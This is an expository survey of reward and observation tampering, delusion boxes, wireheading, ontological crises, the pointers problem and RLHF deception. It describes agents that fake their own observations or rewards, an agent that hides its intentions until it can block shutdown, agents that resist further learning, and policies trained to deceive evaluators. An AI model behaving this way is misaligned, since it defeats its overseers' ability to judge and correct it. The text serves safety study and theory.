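Sometimes the visible part of the reward carries no information about the hidden part. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (Menet, Hersche and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that write a program, test it and use the results to try again. The model can see whether the program passes the tests, but not whether the program and tests match what the user wanted. The paper treats the reward as the sum of a visible part and an independent hidden part. Its regret bound shows that feedback can make up for the model's ignorance of the software it is working with, but that some regret remains however many tests the model runs, because the user's description is ambiguous.

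In experiments with seven models, Menet and colleagues found that feedback helped most when the hidden part of the reward was small. They also clarified the task descriptions in a quantum programming benchmark and confirmed that feedback works better when the description leaves less unspecified. They propose a way to estimate the regret that testing can't remove. A coding assistant could use this estimate to decide when to ask the user what they meant.

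## Does caring about the world stop an agent from fooling its own senses?

An agent can have too much control over its feedback. A robot can cover its camera, and a program may be able to edit the file it reads its results from. Observation tampering means changing the link between the world and the observations so that the world looks better than it is. A caregiver does this by putting in earplugs and counting the quiet as success.

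Ring and Orseau's 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* described the problem using an imaginary device called the "delusion box", which sits between the environment and the agent's sensors. At each step the environment sends an observation $o^e_t$, and the box converts it into the one the agent receives, $o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$, where $d_t$ is a program the agent supplies as part of its action. The box passes everything through unaltered until the agent changes the program. The agent doesn't know about the box at first but can discover it by exploring. Nothing else in the environment can read the program, so the world doesn't react to what the agent chooses to show itself.

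### Four agents with a delusion box

Ring and Orseau consider four agents based on AIXI, which differ only in what they value and how they weight the future.

The reward-seeking agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, so it can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Suppose it gives probability $P$ to the existence of the box, and honest work in a world with a box would earn an average of $\bar r$. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if honest work earns the maximum in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once

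$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

The agent has to be two-thirds sure that the box exists if $\bar r$ is 0.5, and 91% sure if $\bar r$ is 0.9. It can reach either level of confidence by experimenting.

The goal-seeking agent gets utility 1 only the first time its observations meet a certain description, and each step of delay halves the value. If it would need ten steps to reach the goal without the box, and the box can display the right observations in three, it uses the box if $P$ exceeds $2^{-7}$, or about 0.8%. The prediction-seeking agent gets utility for each observation it predicts correctly. It programs the box to show something predictable, such as the same image forever.

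The knowledge-seeking agent wants observations that rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible. Once it understands the box, an observation it wrote itself rules out nothing, so it has to look at the world behind the box to learn more. Ring and Orseau conclude that the ideal version of this agent will not use the box consistently, though it might try the box occasionally to see how it works. They suggest that such an agent may be the best basis for general AI. Hibbard replies that this agent's utility function is very specialised, and that people will want agents with many other goals.

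Ring and Orseau call these results "arguments" because they are not complete proofs. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) gives a short proof for the reward-seeking agent, under stronger assumptions. ("Wireheading" is an older name for this kind of behaviour, after experiments in which rats pressed a bar to stimulate their own brains.) Suppose that one action, tampering, always produces an observed reward of 1, whatever the state of the world, and that honest work produces at most $r_{\text{task}} < 1$ on average. An agent that tampers at every step gets a total of $1/(1-\gamma)$, the highest possible. If it works honestly for one step and then does as well as possible, it gets at most $r_{\text{task}} + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is lower by $1 - r_{\text{task}}$. Every optimal policy therefore tampers at every step. The proof doesn't depend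 on what the honest work achieves, because that affects the agent's utility only through the observed reward.

A reward-seeking agent that uses the box still has a practical interest in the outside world. It only has to fake one number, so it can keep watching for anything that might interfere with its program. Ring and Orseau argue that under some conditions it behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) extends this reasoning to an agent that expects people to shut it down if they discover the tampering. It would have reason to behave well and hide its intentions until it could prevent the shutdown.

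### Giving utility to the whole history

A reward-seeking agent values whatever number arrives. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent that calculates utility for itself from its interaction history. Dewey called it an "observation-utility maximiser", but in the terms used here its utility function is history-based, because it can depend on the agent's actions as well as its observations. The agent chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

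$$\sum_h P(h \mid a)\,U(h),$$

where $h$ is a possible future history and $P(h \mid a)$ is its probability if the agent takes that action.

An agent whose utility function depends on its actions as well as its observations can treat a faked observation differently from a real one. For example, "painted the lamp, then saw green" and "left the lamp alone, then saw green" are different histories, so they can have different utilities. The goal-seeking agent with the delusion box cannot make this distinction because its utility function depends only on what it observes.

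There is often a reward function that would stop an agent from fooling its own senses. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent on a grid that should push a diamond into a goal area. The agent sees only four squares, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in the goal area. Certain squares let it add fake diamonds to its view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. It gets the most reward by filling its view with fakes and then walking to the goal. A history-based reward could prevent this by giving reward only if the agent moves up once, moves right once and then stops, which is the best way to deliver the real diamond. The same method works whenever some deterministic policy reliably completes the task, since the reward can depend on following that policy exactly. But a designer who already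 knows the right policy could program it into the agent directly. It is harder to write a function that rewards the agent for succeeding in ways the designer hasn't thought of.

Dewey's solution was to let the agent learn its utility function. It starts with many candidates and uses its history to decide how probable each one is, so the value of an action becomes

$$\sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\,U(h).$$

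*value learners and wireheading*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a drone that can deliver someone's sandwich to their workplace or their home. The drone judges each possible future by the utility functions that would be probable if that future happened. This gives it a reason to find out what the person wants, but could also give it a reason to create misleading evidence for a utility function that is easy to satisfy, unless the rule for updating the probabilities prevents this.

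General utility functions took longer to fit into the theory of AIXI. Some of AIXI's hypotheses predict the agent's observations only up to a certain step, so a utility function on complete histories doesn't cover them. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare two remedies. One treats the missing probability as a chance of death and assigns a utility to the unfinished history. The other treats it as ignorance about what comes next. They prove that an optimal policy exists for a broad class of continuous utility functions, including earlier proposals such as Hibbard's, but the designer still has to choose the function.

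### Hibbard's answer

Hibbard constructs a utility function on histories from one on hidden states. First, the agent finds the most probable model of its environment, given its history $h$:

$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_q P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q).$$

Here $q$ is a program that may make random choices, $P(h \mid q)$ is the probability that it would produce the agent's observations in response to the agent's actions, and $\rho(q) = 2^{-|q|}$ is its prior probability, where $|q|$ is its length in bits. Each extra bit halves the prior, so a longer program is chosen only if it makes the history sufficiently more probable. Hibbard's agent keeps only the best hypothesis, unlike AIXI, which keeps every hypothesis that fits its history.

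The agent then averages utility over everything that could have happened inside that model:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\,u_q(h, z),$$

where $q = \lambda(h)$ and $z$ is a possible sequence of the model's hidden states. This is the same kind of average as the expected utility of a belief state, except that it covers whole sequences of states and uses a learned model.

The designer can't write $u_q$ in full before the agent has learned $q$, so the designer supplies a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", which the agent has to match to something in its model. During a training period, the agent follows a different utility function that makes it learn about its environment. It then switches to the one its designer intended.

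### Three hidden variables

Hibbard tests the idea on a very small world. Its state consists of three yes-or-no variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$, which change as follows:

$$s_t = r_{t-1} \text{ xor } v_{t-1} \text{ with probability } 0.99, \qquad r_t = s_{t-1}, \qquad v_t = r_{t-1}.$$

"Xor" is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. In the other 1% of cases, $s_t$ takes the opposite value. The agent normally observes $s$ and $v$ but not $r$. At each step it guesses a value, and its utility is 1 if the guess equals $r$ and 0 otherwise. It can also turn on a delusion box, which replaces both observations with values the agent chooses. Its actions don't affect the three variables.

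During training, the agent can discover that the world contains more than it observes. Apart from rare random flips, its two observations usually repeat a sequence of seven steps. Two yes-or-no variables have only four combinations, so they can't record a position in a cycle of seven. If the agent turns the box on for a few steps and then off again, the sequence usually continues as if nothing had interrupted it, so something behind the box must be storing the position. Hibbard wrote a program to check 1,458 sets of simple rules, and only the true rules, with the inputs to "xor" in either order, produced the sequence. He concludes that after enough training, the agent will very probably learn the right model.

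The description "the variable that I do not observe" then picks out $r$ in the agent's model. If the agent thinks $r$ is true with probability $p$, guessing "true" has an expected utility of $p$ and guessing "false" has $1-p$. Its best expected utility is the larger of the two, which is 0.5 when it has no idea and close to 1 when it is nearly sure. To increase its utility, it has to improve its estimate of $r$, which requires seeing $s$ and $v$. The box can make the observations look like anything, but it can't make the guesses more accurate, so Hibbard's agent leaves the box off.

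In Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, the agent guesses correctly 99% of the time if it keeps looking and 50% of the time if it leaves the box on. The first figure is slightly too low for the rules as written. Since $r$ is always equal to the previous value of $s$, an agent that has just seen $s$ knows $r$ for certain. The random flips matter only once it stops looking:

| Steps with the box on | Chance that the next guess is right |
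|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 99% |
| 7 | 96% |
| 70 | 72% |
| 350 | 51% |

An agent loses a little utility from even one step with the box on, but so little that it could use the box briefly if it had some other reason to.

In Hibbard's second example, the agent values a variable it can see. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random, and the agent has to guess it one step ahead. The agent can be certain of three guesses in every four and has an even chance on the other, so its average utility is 0.875. If it leaves the box on, the average falls to 0.5. An agent that only wanted its guess to match the observation would instead use the box to display whatever it had guessed, so the two would always match.

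### Painting the lamp green

The vaccine agent from earlier, which looks at a lamp before it ships or discards each batch, shows the same difference. Suppose it can paint the lamp to always look green.

A second agent has the same lamp and the same model, but it gets a utility of 1 for each green light it sees. The table shows the expected utility per batch.

| What the agent values | Lamp left alone | Lamp painted green |
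|---|---|---|
| Green lights | 0.76 | 1 |
| Sending out good vaccine | 0.64 | 0.40 |

The agent that counts green lights gains 0.24 by painting. The other agent knows that a painted lamp looks green whatever the batch is like, so a green light leaves the chance of good vaccine at 80%. It then ships everything, as it would with no lamp at all, and loses the benefit of discarding batches after a red light. (It is a coincidence that the gain and the loss are equal.)

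This protection depends on the agent's model of its sensor. If someone else painted the lamp without the agent's knowledge, it would take each green light to mean a 94.7% chance of good vaccine and overestimate how well it was doing. The agent can notice tampering only if its model of the world allows for it. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the sensor's condition part of each world state, as a function that turns the true reward into the observed one. The function returns the true reward if the sensor works normally, and always returns 1 if someone has fixed the sensor at 1.

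The same idea applies to the lamp. Suppose the agent initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the lamp has been painted. A working lamp shows green for 20 batches in a row only about 0.4% of the time, so after such a run the agent should think there is a 71% chance of paint. If it became certain that the lamp was painted, it would give up as much as 0.24 per batch to have the lamp cleaned.

### Why tampering doesn't pay, and when it might

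Hibbard acknowledges that he argues from examples and hasn't proved his claim for a broad class of agents. A short argument covers many more cases. The delusion box runs a program that the agent wrote. If the agent left the box off, it could run the same program itself on the original observations, work out what the box would have shown, and act accordingly. It can therefore achieve anything without the box that it could achieve with it. If its utility depends only on things in the world that the box doesn't affect, then using the box can never increase its expected utility. This assumes that the agent's model is correct and that thinking takes no time or resources.

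Everitt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with graphs in which arrows show what can influence what. For an ordinary reward-seeking agent, one path goes from its action to the condition of its sensor, then to the observation, then to the reward. Because of this path, tampering with the sensor may increase the agent's reward, though the graph can't show that it does, because an arrow means only that an influence is possible. If the agent's utility depends on the state of the world instead, the observation can affect utility only by changing what the agent does next. Everitt and colleagues show that the agent's only reason to influence the observation is then to make it more informative. For example, the agent might clean a camera lens, but it has no reason to tape pictures of diamonds to it.

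Neither argument shows that tampering must do harm. An agent loses by blinding itself only if what it would have seen could change its decisions. With the worse lamp from earlier, the agent ships every batch whatever it sees, so it loses nothing by painting that lamp, and it would do so if paint made the lamp last longer.

Hibbard points out that once an agent has learned the rules and current state of a deterministic world, it can predict everything, so it has no reason to keep looking. He answers that our universe is random at a fundamental level and that no agent can learn to predict it perfectly. This gives an agent a reason to observe some things. But many valuable facts hardly change once an agent knows them, and the benefit of checking them again may be tiny. A large enough reason to tamper with its senses would outweigh that benefit.

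Other people can give the agent a reason to fool its own senses. Suppose that an inspector sees the lamp too and lets the agent ship more vaccine when it is green. The lamp now affects the world through the inspector's decisions as well as the agent's later actions, so even an agent that values only good vaccine might benefit from painting it. If the inspector used a separate lamp, the agent could paint that one and keep its own in working order. Everitt and colleagues make the corresponding point about reward-seeking agents. When such an agent shares its observations with the reward function, it may avoid tampering because it needs the information itself, but separate sensors remove that restraint.

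It also matters which part of the world the agent values. A lamp is part of the world, so a utility function on world states could give utility to the lamp being green. Similarly, if an agent values human satisfaction, the easiest way to increase it may be to change the humans. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of an AI that performs brain surgery on a person so that the AI gets rewards whether or not it helps. He proposes judging future events by the values people had when the agent learned its model, so that the agent gains nothing by changing those values later.

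Reasoning about hidden states doesn't prevent tampering by itself. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers an agent in a POMDP that can take an action called REWIRE, after which every reward is high. If the agent maximises total reward, REWIRE is better than any honest policy, whether the agent plans with belief states or with its whole history. The vaccine agent is different because painting the lamp doesn't change what a spoiled batch is worth to it.

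An agent could also rewrite its utility function to count green lights, then satisfy it by painting the lamp. Hibbard proves that his agent won't do this if it modifies itself only when the change is a strict improvement and nothing else can alter its program. The agent judges the change by its current utility function, which rates a future self that counts green lights as worse because it would send out too much spoiled vaccine. The proof applies to any utility function, so an agent that already counts green lights will also keep doing so.

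Hibbard's formula assigns utility to a variable in the agent's model, not to the thing that variable represents. In his example, the agent's utility depends on $r'$, its model's version of $r$, and the two match only because the agent has learned the right model. An agent that modelled a pistol as a hair dryer might shoot itself while trying to dry its hair, even if it had not tampered with its senses. A better model would correct such mistakes, but it could also change what the agent's utility function refers to.

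### When the reward depends on beliefs

Everitt and colleagues take the idea of a "belief-based reward" from Hibbard. The reward function receives the agent's belief state instead of its latest observation. Observations still matter because they keep the beliefs accurate, but an impressive observation that the agent knows to be fake earns no reward. This idea is broader than Hibbard's formula, since the belief state might be a list of probabilities or the internal state of a neural network, whose numbers have no fixed meaning.

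When an agent's reward depends on its beliefs, a change in its predictive model can reverse what it prefers, even though nothing in the world has changed. Suppose that the vaccine agent represents its beliefs by two numbers, where (0.9, 0.1) means a 90% chance that the vaccine in the store is good, and its reward rises with the first number. Further training then produces a model that predicts equally well but puts the two numbers in the opposite order, so the same evidence now gives (0.1, 0.9). If nobody changes the reward function, the agent's reward is highest when it is sure that the vaccine has spoiled, so it has a reason to switch off the fridge. Everitt and colleagues use the same pair of numbers to show how this happens, and they call such reversals "time-inconsistent".

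How the agent deals with this depends on how it plans. One kind of agent takes into account that its later self will choose actions with a different model. It may try to keep its present model, and so resist further learning, to stop that later self from working against it. It could also accept a new model and make sure its reward function changes to match.

A second kind of agent plans as if its present model would guide all its later actions, and it judges the future by the beliefs this model would produce. It gains nothing by changing its later model, either to protect its goal or to make itself believe that all is well. Everitt and colleagues show this assuming that the reward function is fixed and the predictive model doesn't directly affect the outside world. However, the agent also does nothing to prevent a reversal. If its designers retrain the model, they have to make sure the reward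 function still reads it correctly.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that belief-based rewards can solve the observation tampering problem, but only if the reward function correctly determines from the agent's beliefs whether the task is complete. If it misclassifies some belief states, the agent may seek out situations that produce them. The beliefs must also contain the relevant information, which a model trained only to predict observations may leave out. In the diamond example, the method works because the agent sees the real diamond before it can add any fakes, and because it can remove the fakes later. Keeping track of the real diamond's location therefore helps the model predict later observations.

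Hibbard discusses a related conflict in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. The agent's first model of the world will be rough, so the utility function based on it will be too. Its designers will want it to update both as it learns, but the agent might calculate that removing the updates from its own program would give it more utility by its current standard. One of Hibbard's proposals uses two agents. The first only learns a model and never acts in the world. The second receives the finished model, and a utility function based on it, before it starts to act. This lets the designers decide how accurate the model has to be before an agent acts on it.

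All these arguments concern agents that choose the best policy for their utility function, but a learning algorithm may settle on a worse one. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents trained on two tasks with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, received a reward for relieving an internal need. The total reward they could earn this way was provably limited, and solving the task was the optimal policy at every setting the researchers checked. In both tasks, the agents still relieved their needs and ended the episode with the task unsolved. They did worse than agents that received no such signal. A modest penalty for resetting the signal was enough to bring them back to the task.

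## What happens to the goal when the agent's concepts change or belong to someone else?

The ontology of an agent's world model is the set of things and properties the model contains, such as batches of vaccine and whether they have spoiled. A utility function on world states can refer only to what is in this ontology. This is a problem if the agent has to learn its model, because its designers must describe the goal before they know what the model will contain, and the agent may later replace that model with a better one.

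### Describing a goal in advance

Hibbard distinguishes three cases by how much the designer knows about the environment. In chess, the designer knows everything, so the agent can start with a complete model and the designer can assign utilities directly to its states. If the designer knows nothing, a utility function based on a model is impossible. The physical world is in between. It is too complicated to program in advance, but designers know that it contains people, businesses, pollutants and crops. They can therefore give the agent specifications to match to its model, like "John Smith is healthy" in the last section. A specification for one person might include a name, address, physical description and recordings. Hibbard suggests that people similarly learn a model of the world, then attach their motives to parts of it, such as their mothers.

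An agent that maximises a reward it receives needs no description of the world, but Hibbard argues that its designer still has to know a lot about the environment to be sure that the reward accurately reflects what the agent should be doing. Utility functions on observations have the same difficulty, because a designer can't choose a good one without some idea of what the observations indicate.

A specification can also fail to match exactly one variable. In the example with three hidden variables, "the variable that I do not observe" worked because the model had only one such variable. With two, the description would be ambiguous, and with none it would match nothing. An agent that finds no match either fails or keeps learning in case a match appears later. Hibbard assumes that a matching algorithm exists but doesn't describe it. He also expects agents to keep improving their models, so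 even a good match may change later.

### Translating the goal

An agent can adopt a model to which its utility function no longer applies. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. His example is an agent that knows classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility depends on temperature, which depends on how atoms move. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model. The agent can't compare plans until it has some way to evaluate the new model's states.

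AIXI doesn't have this problem, because its utility depends only on its observations, and the set of possible observations stays the same whatever model it uses. De Blanc rejects this solution because the agent may manipulate its reward signal.

He proposes translating the utility function instead. Suppose that both models have a finite number of hidden states and share the same actions and observations. Let $f(s' \mid s)$ be the probability that the new state $s$ corresponds to the old state $s'$. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it might correspond to:

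$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{s'} f(s' \mid s)\,U_{\text{old}}(s').$$

The hard part is finding $f$. De Blanc adds a second map, $g$, from old states to new ones, and looks for the pair that best lets each model imitate the other. To test a pair, start in a state of the new model, translate it with $f$, use the old model to predict the effect of an action, and translate the prediction back with $g$. The result should be close to the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and translated states should produce the same observations as the originals. This means choosing $f$ and $g$ to minimise

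$$\sum_a D(T^a_{\text{new}} \,\|\, g\,T^a_{\text{old}} f) + D(O_{\text{new}} \,\|\, O_{\text{old}} f) + \sum_a D(T^a_{\text{old}} \,\|\, f\,T^a_{\text{new}}\,g) + D(O_{\text{old}} \,\|\, O_{\text{new}}\,g).$$

$T^a$ is the table of transition probabilities for action $a$, and $O$ is the table of observation probabilities. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence summed over states, and it measures how far the translated probabilities are from the originals. It is zero if they match exactly and infinite if the translation gives zero probability to something that is possible in the original model.

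This formula doesn't depend on the names or order of the states. The method could therefore undo the reversal from the last section, where retraining swapped the numbers for spoiled and good vaccine. The lamp is green more often for good batches, so only a map that swaps the numbers back predicts the lamp's color correctly.

De Blanc tested the method on a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four places in a row. It can move left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor really has five places. A simple search program, run ten times from random starting points, found several candidate maps. The best one was roughly this:

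| Place in the new model | Corresponding place in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The right end therefore gets utility 1 and every other place gets 0, as most people would expect.

The translation is much less exact in the middle of the corridor. Moving right from place 2 takes the agent to place 3, but the translated old model gives place 3 only a 28% chance and place 4 a 72% chance. This is harmless when the goal concerns an end of the corridor, but it could matter for a goal that can be met to different degrees. Suppose each place in the old corridor was worth its number, from 1 to 4. The five new places would be worth about 1, 2, 2.5, 3 and 4, so a step in the middle would gain half as much as a step at either end. Spacing the values evenly seems at least as sensible, but the method provides no reason to prefer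 it.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it needs too much computation for large models. It also doesn't cover continuous models, models with time steps of different lengths, or an agent whose sensors or motors have changed. The map depends only on how states behave and what the agent observes in them, and more computing power would not remove this limit. If the vaccine agent had no lamp and no other evidence of a batch's condition, a map that mixed up good and spoiled batches would score as well as the correct map.

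### Looking for the carbon

In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) calls the same difficulty "ontology identification". He considers a system that learns what to value from labelled examples. The system has to locate within its own world model the things that the labels refer to, and keep locating them when that model changes.

Suppose programmers want the system to make diamond. They have an atomic model of physics, and they label each training outcome with the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. They write a tool that finds the atoms in the system's first world model. Later, the system develops a nuclear model, whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool may now find no carbon anywhere, in which case every outcome in the new model gets the same score.

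The system might still act. Soares points out that its choices would depend on the tiny remaining probability that the world contains fundamental carbon atoms. Suppose that this probability is one in a million. Making a tonne of ordinary diamond now has utility 0. Using the same resources to search for fundamental carbon atoms would yield a utility of 1,000 if they existed, so the search has an expected utility of 0.001. The system therefore searches instead of making diamond.

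People can see that nuclei with six protons are carbon atoms. Soares suggested that a system might work this out by returning to its training data, using its better model to infer what the labels described, and attaching the labels to that. He thought this approach was promising but that formalising it would require new ideas. He also suspected that it would require a better understanding of models with several levels, because people rarely think about their surroundings at the level of atoms.

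Designers can't avoid the problem by building in the right physics. Soares's *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (2015) points out that the world looked Newtonian to scientists in past centuries, and that modern theories may also prove mistaken or incomplete. The article *ontology identification* describes an imaginary agent with enormous computing power that considers only hypotheses written in the atomic physics of 1900. The agent's goal of making diamond applies to every hypothesis it considers, but all those hypotheses are false because our universe is nuclear and quantum-mechanical.

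Some translations also require a decision that the old goal doesn't settle. The physics of 1900 had one kind of carbon, while nuclear physics has several, including carbon-14, which slowly decays into nitrogen. The old utility function doesn't determine whether a diamond made of carbon-14 is as good as an ordinary one. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an interview on the AI alignment podcast AXRP, Armstrong puts such questions on a range from a car painted a slightly different colour, which is obviously still a car, to extreme changes of ontology, where it is unclear what the agent should do.

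### Can the agent avoid translating?

Xu and Hubinger, whose classification of utility functions appeared in the first section, propose making utilities conditional on the agent's model of the world. Their example is Alice, who has a utility for every state of a three-dimensional world and then finds out that the world has four dimensions. Her utility function doesn't cover four-dimensional states. A four-dimensional state contains infinitely many three-dimensional ones, but she could conclude that she now gets infinite utility only if the utility of the whole were the sum of the utilities of its parts. If her utilities were always conditional on the world having three dimensions, she would respond to the discovery by asking what utility function she should have now. Xu and Hubinger conclude that such agents resist ontological crises by switching to a different utility function.

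This prevents the agent from applying a utility function where it makes no sense, but someone still has to supply the new one, perhaps for a model nobody has thought of yet. The agent also needs a way to act while it is unsure which model is right. Averaging over models requires a common scale for their utilities. Xu and Hubinger's conditional agents act only on the most probable possibility, so a small change in the evidence could replace an agent's whole goal.

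A designer could instead keep the original ontology permanently and let the agent consider only models that come with a mapping back to it. The original ontology would have to be vague about how the world works, so that many detailed models could fit it. This agent would always know what its goal referred to, but it could never adopt a model that didn't fit, however well that model predicted.

Kosoy's reward functions need no map, because they depend on what the agent would observe under different policies, and any model can predict that. Designers would specify a test for diamond instead of a rule for counting carbon atoms, and the test would still work after the system learned about nuclei. But any errors in the test would become errors in the goal. For example, jewellers' thermal probes also identify moissanite, a form of silicon carbide, as diamond. The reward function also depends on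 which sensors and actions the agent has, so designers would have to extend it whenever they added a new sensor.

Xu and Hubinger also observe that people used to think they were separate from their environment, and could still act after learning that they were made of atoms. They suggest that AI systems might be robust in the same way. But the discovery of atoms added a lower level to people's models of the world without removing the upper one, so parents who learned about atoms still had their children in their models.

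Losing religious faith is a harder test, because many of a believer's goals depend on it. The entry *ontological crisis* on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site, calls this a clear human example. The believer's goals may suddenly seem obsolete or even nonsensical, and the person has to rebuild their preferences to fit a new view of the world. People get through this, but not always with their old goals. A changed goal should worry a designer more than an agent that stops acting, because an agent that competently pursues a slightly different goal is much harder to notice.

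### Helping someone who has a different model

If one agent tries to help another, their ontologies can differ even if neither ever changes its model. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, described this case in 2020 and called it the pointers problem.

Wentworth represents a person as an ideal agent whose utility depends on latent variables, such as trees, cars and other people, in their causal model of the world. The person wants their friends to be happy, and believing that they are happy is not enough. But "happy" is a variable in the person's model, and if nothing in the world corresponds to it, it has no true value that could differ from the person's estimate.

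The pointers problem is to find out what, if anything, in the world or in another agent's model corresponds to each of the person's latent variables, and to explain what "corresponds" means. Some variables, such as trees, seem manageable. Trees are a pattern that occurs all over the Earth, and examining one helps to predict others, so even an alien with a very different model could recognise them. The concept of a perpetual motion machine probably corresponds to nothing.

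A person doesn't have to calculate their whole utility function to act on it. Suppose their utility is the total happiness of everyone on Earth. If two actions differ only in how they affect one neighbour, the person only has to compare the neighbour's happiness in the two cases. They can therefore value the happiness of strangers they will never affect or even think about. An AI that tried to infer their values from their choices would find no sign that they value those strangers' happiness.

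The AI could ask people directly, but they can judge only what they see. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures from different possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds, one of which contains a genocide in an obscure country. If the pictures don't show the genocide, people rank that world as highly as a similar one without it. If some pictures show mass graves, those pictures probably come from news broadcasts, and the AI may conclude that people want to keep mass graves out of the news.

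People could rank the AI's possible actions instead, but then they would have to predict the results themselves, and they would need the AI most where their own predictions were poor. If the AI uses their model, it predicts badly, but a better model may lack the variables they care about.

Describing a goal in ordinary language could solve much of the problem if the AI is capable enough to understand what people mean and its concepts are similar to theirs. But the same word can stand for different things. A person who asks for a fusion power generator may assume that it includes safety features, while the AI's concept may cover only the most efficient way to produce fusion. Even if the AI knows exactly what the person means, its designers still have to make it act on that knowledge.

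### Whose model should the AI trust?

Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, separates the mismatch between ontologies from several related problems. One is that people lack the computing power to evaluate their own values fully. Another is that many different utility functions fit the same behaviour. A third is that an AI might manipulate people into having values that are easier to satisfy.

Demski illustrates the mismatch with depression. People often talk as if depression were a single hidden condition that causes symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a group of symptoms that reinforce one another. Suppose an AI has a detailed model of these symptoms and no variable for depression. It should be better than people at reducing depression, but the thing they want it to reduce doesn't appear in its model. It would fail them if it merely convinced them that depression was cured, and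 it would perform poorly if it went back to their cruder model.

Wentworth treats this as a problem of translation, much as de Blanc does. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, in which case the AI should recognise this rather than simply use the best one available. He suggests judging the AI's model from the person's point of view. Someone may trust an expert psychiatrist to recognise depression better than they can themselves, even if they don't understand the psychiatrist's theory. Similarly, an AI could pursue people's values using models that those people have reason to believe track what they care about. They would need reason to believe that the AI's estimates matched the truth, because if the estimates only had to match their own, the AI could achieve this by fooling them.

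On this view, the AI has to learn what people believe as well as what they want. If the AI were convinced that the moon was made of blue cheese, people might reject its plans even if it knew their utility function perfectly. Because people's beliefs are often wrong, Demski wants the AI to use the beliefs they would endorse on reflection, but these are much harder to identify than the beliefs they have now.

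Wentworth's example of a person who values the happiness of ghosts is difficult for any of these approaches. The person wants ghosts to be happy, and doesn't just want to think that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do for this person.

If there are no ghosts, none of them is unhappy, and a person who cares about ghosts' happiness presumably has other values that still apply. But if the person cared only about ghosts, all outcomes in a world without ghosts would be equally good. Their decisions would then depend on the small chance that ghosts exist, like those of the system looking for fundamental carbon atoms.

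Demski gives a harder version of the example, in which almost everyone in a community tries to keep the ghosts of their ancestors happy, and this is their main reason for being honest, working hard and not murdering their relatives. Learning that there are no ghosts would affect far more than their rituals. The AI might still manage if it could predict how their values would change when they found out.

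In Demski's final version, the people don't trust their own reaction. They know they would eventually find something else to believe, but they can't be sure now that it would be right, and they would want to think carefully first. The AI therefore can't learn what they value by predicting their immediate reaction. Their past behaviour may not help either, because someone who lit incense for the ghosts may also have liked the smell or wanted to fit in with the neighbours. There may be nothing definite for the AI to discover until the people have thought it through.

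### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Two agents can share an ontology and still have trouble if one has to judge the other's work on incomplete evidence. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models. In a simple form of RLHF, people are shown pairs of runs and choose the one they prefer from each pair. An algorithm infers the value of each run from these choices, and the AI learns to produce runs with high inferred value.

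In the version that Lang and colleagues analyse, the AI sees the full state of the environment, but the human evaluator sees only observations. When comparing two runs, the evaluator forms beliefs about what happened in each and tends to choose the one with the higher expected value. The learning algorithm wrongly assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so with enough comparisons it learns how good each run looks to the evaluator, and the AI learns to look good. Real evaluators don't know exactly what policy the AI is following. If they did, and were ideal reasoners, learning to look good would be harmless, because the policy's average apparent value would equal its average true value.

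Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the trained policy with a truly optimal one. In "deceptive inflation", the trained policy looks better to the evaluator, who overestimates its results more. In "overjustification", the evaluator underestimates its results less, but the policy achieves less. They give the example of a PhD student who meets with an adviser for an hour a week. If the student spends the whole hour describing last week's work, the adviser is better informed, but they have no time left to plan what to do next.

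They prove that at least one of these failures must occur if the policy that looks best isn't truly optimal, the truly optimal policy doesn't look best, and each state always produces the same observation. The central step is short. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true average value of policy $\pi$, $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ its apparent average value, and $E^+(\pi)$ and $E^-(\pi)$ the average amounts by which the evaluator overestimates and underestimates its runs. Then

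$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = E^+(\pi) - E^-(\pi).$$

Compared with the truly optimal policy, the trained policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$, so $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is larger. This difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so there must be more overestimation or less underestimation.

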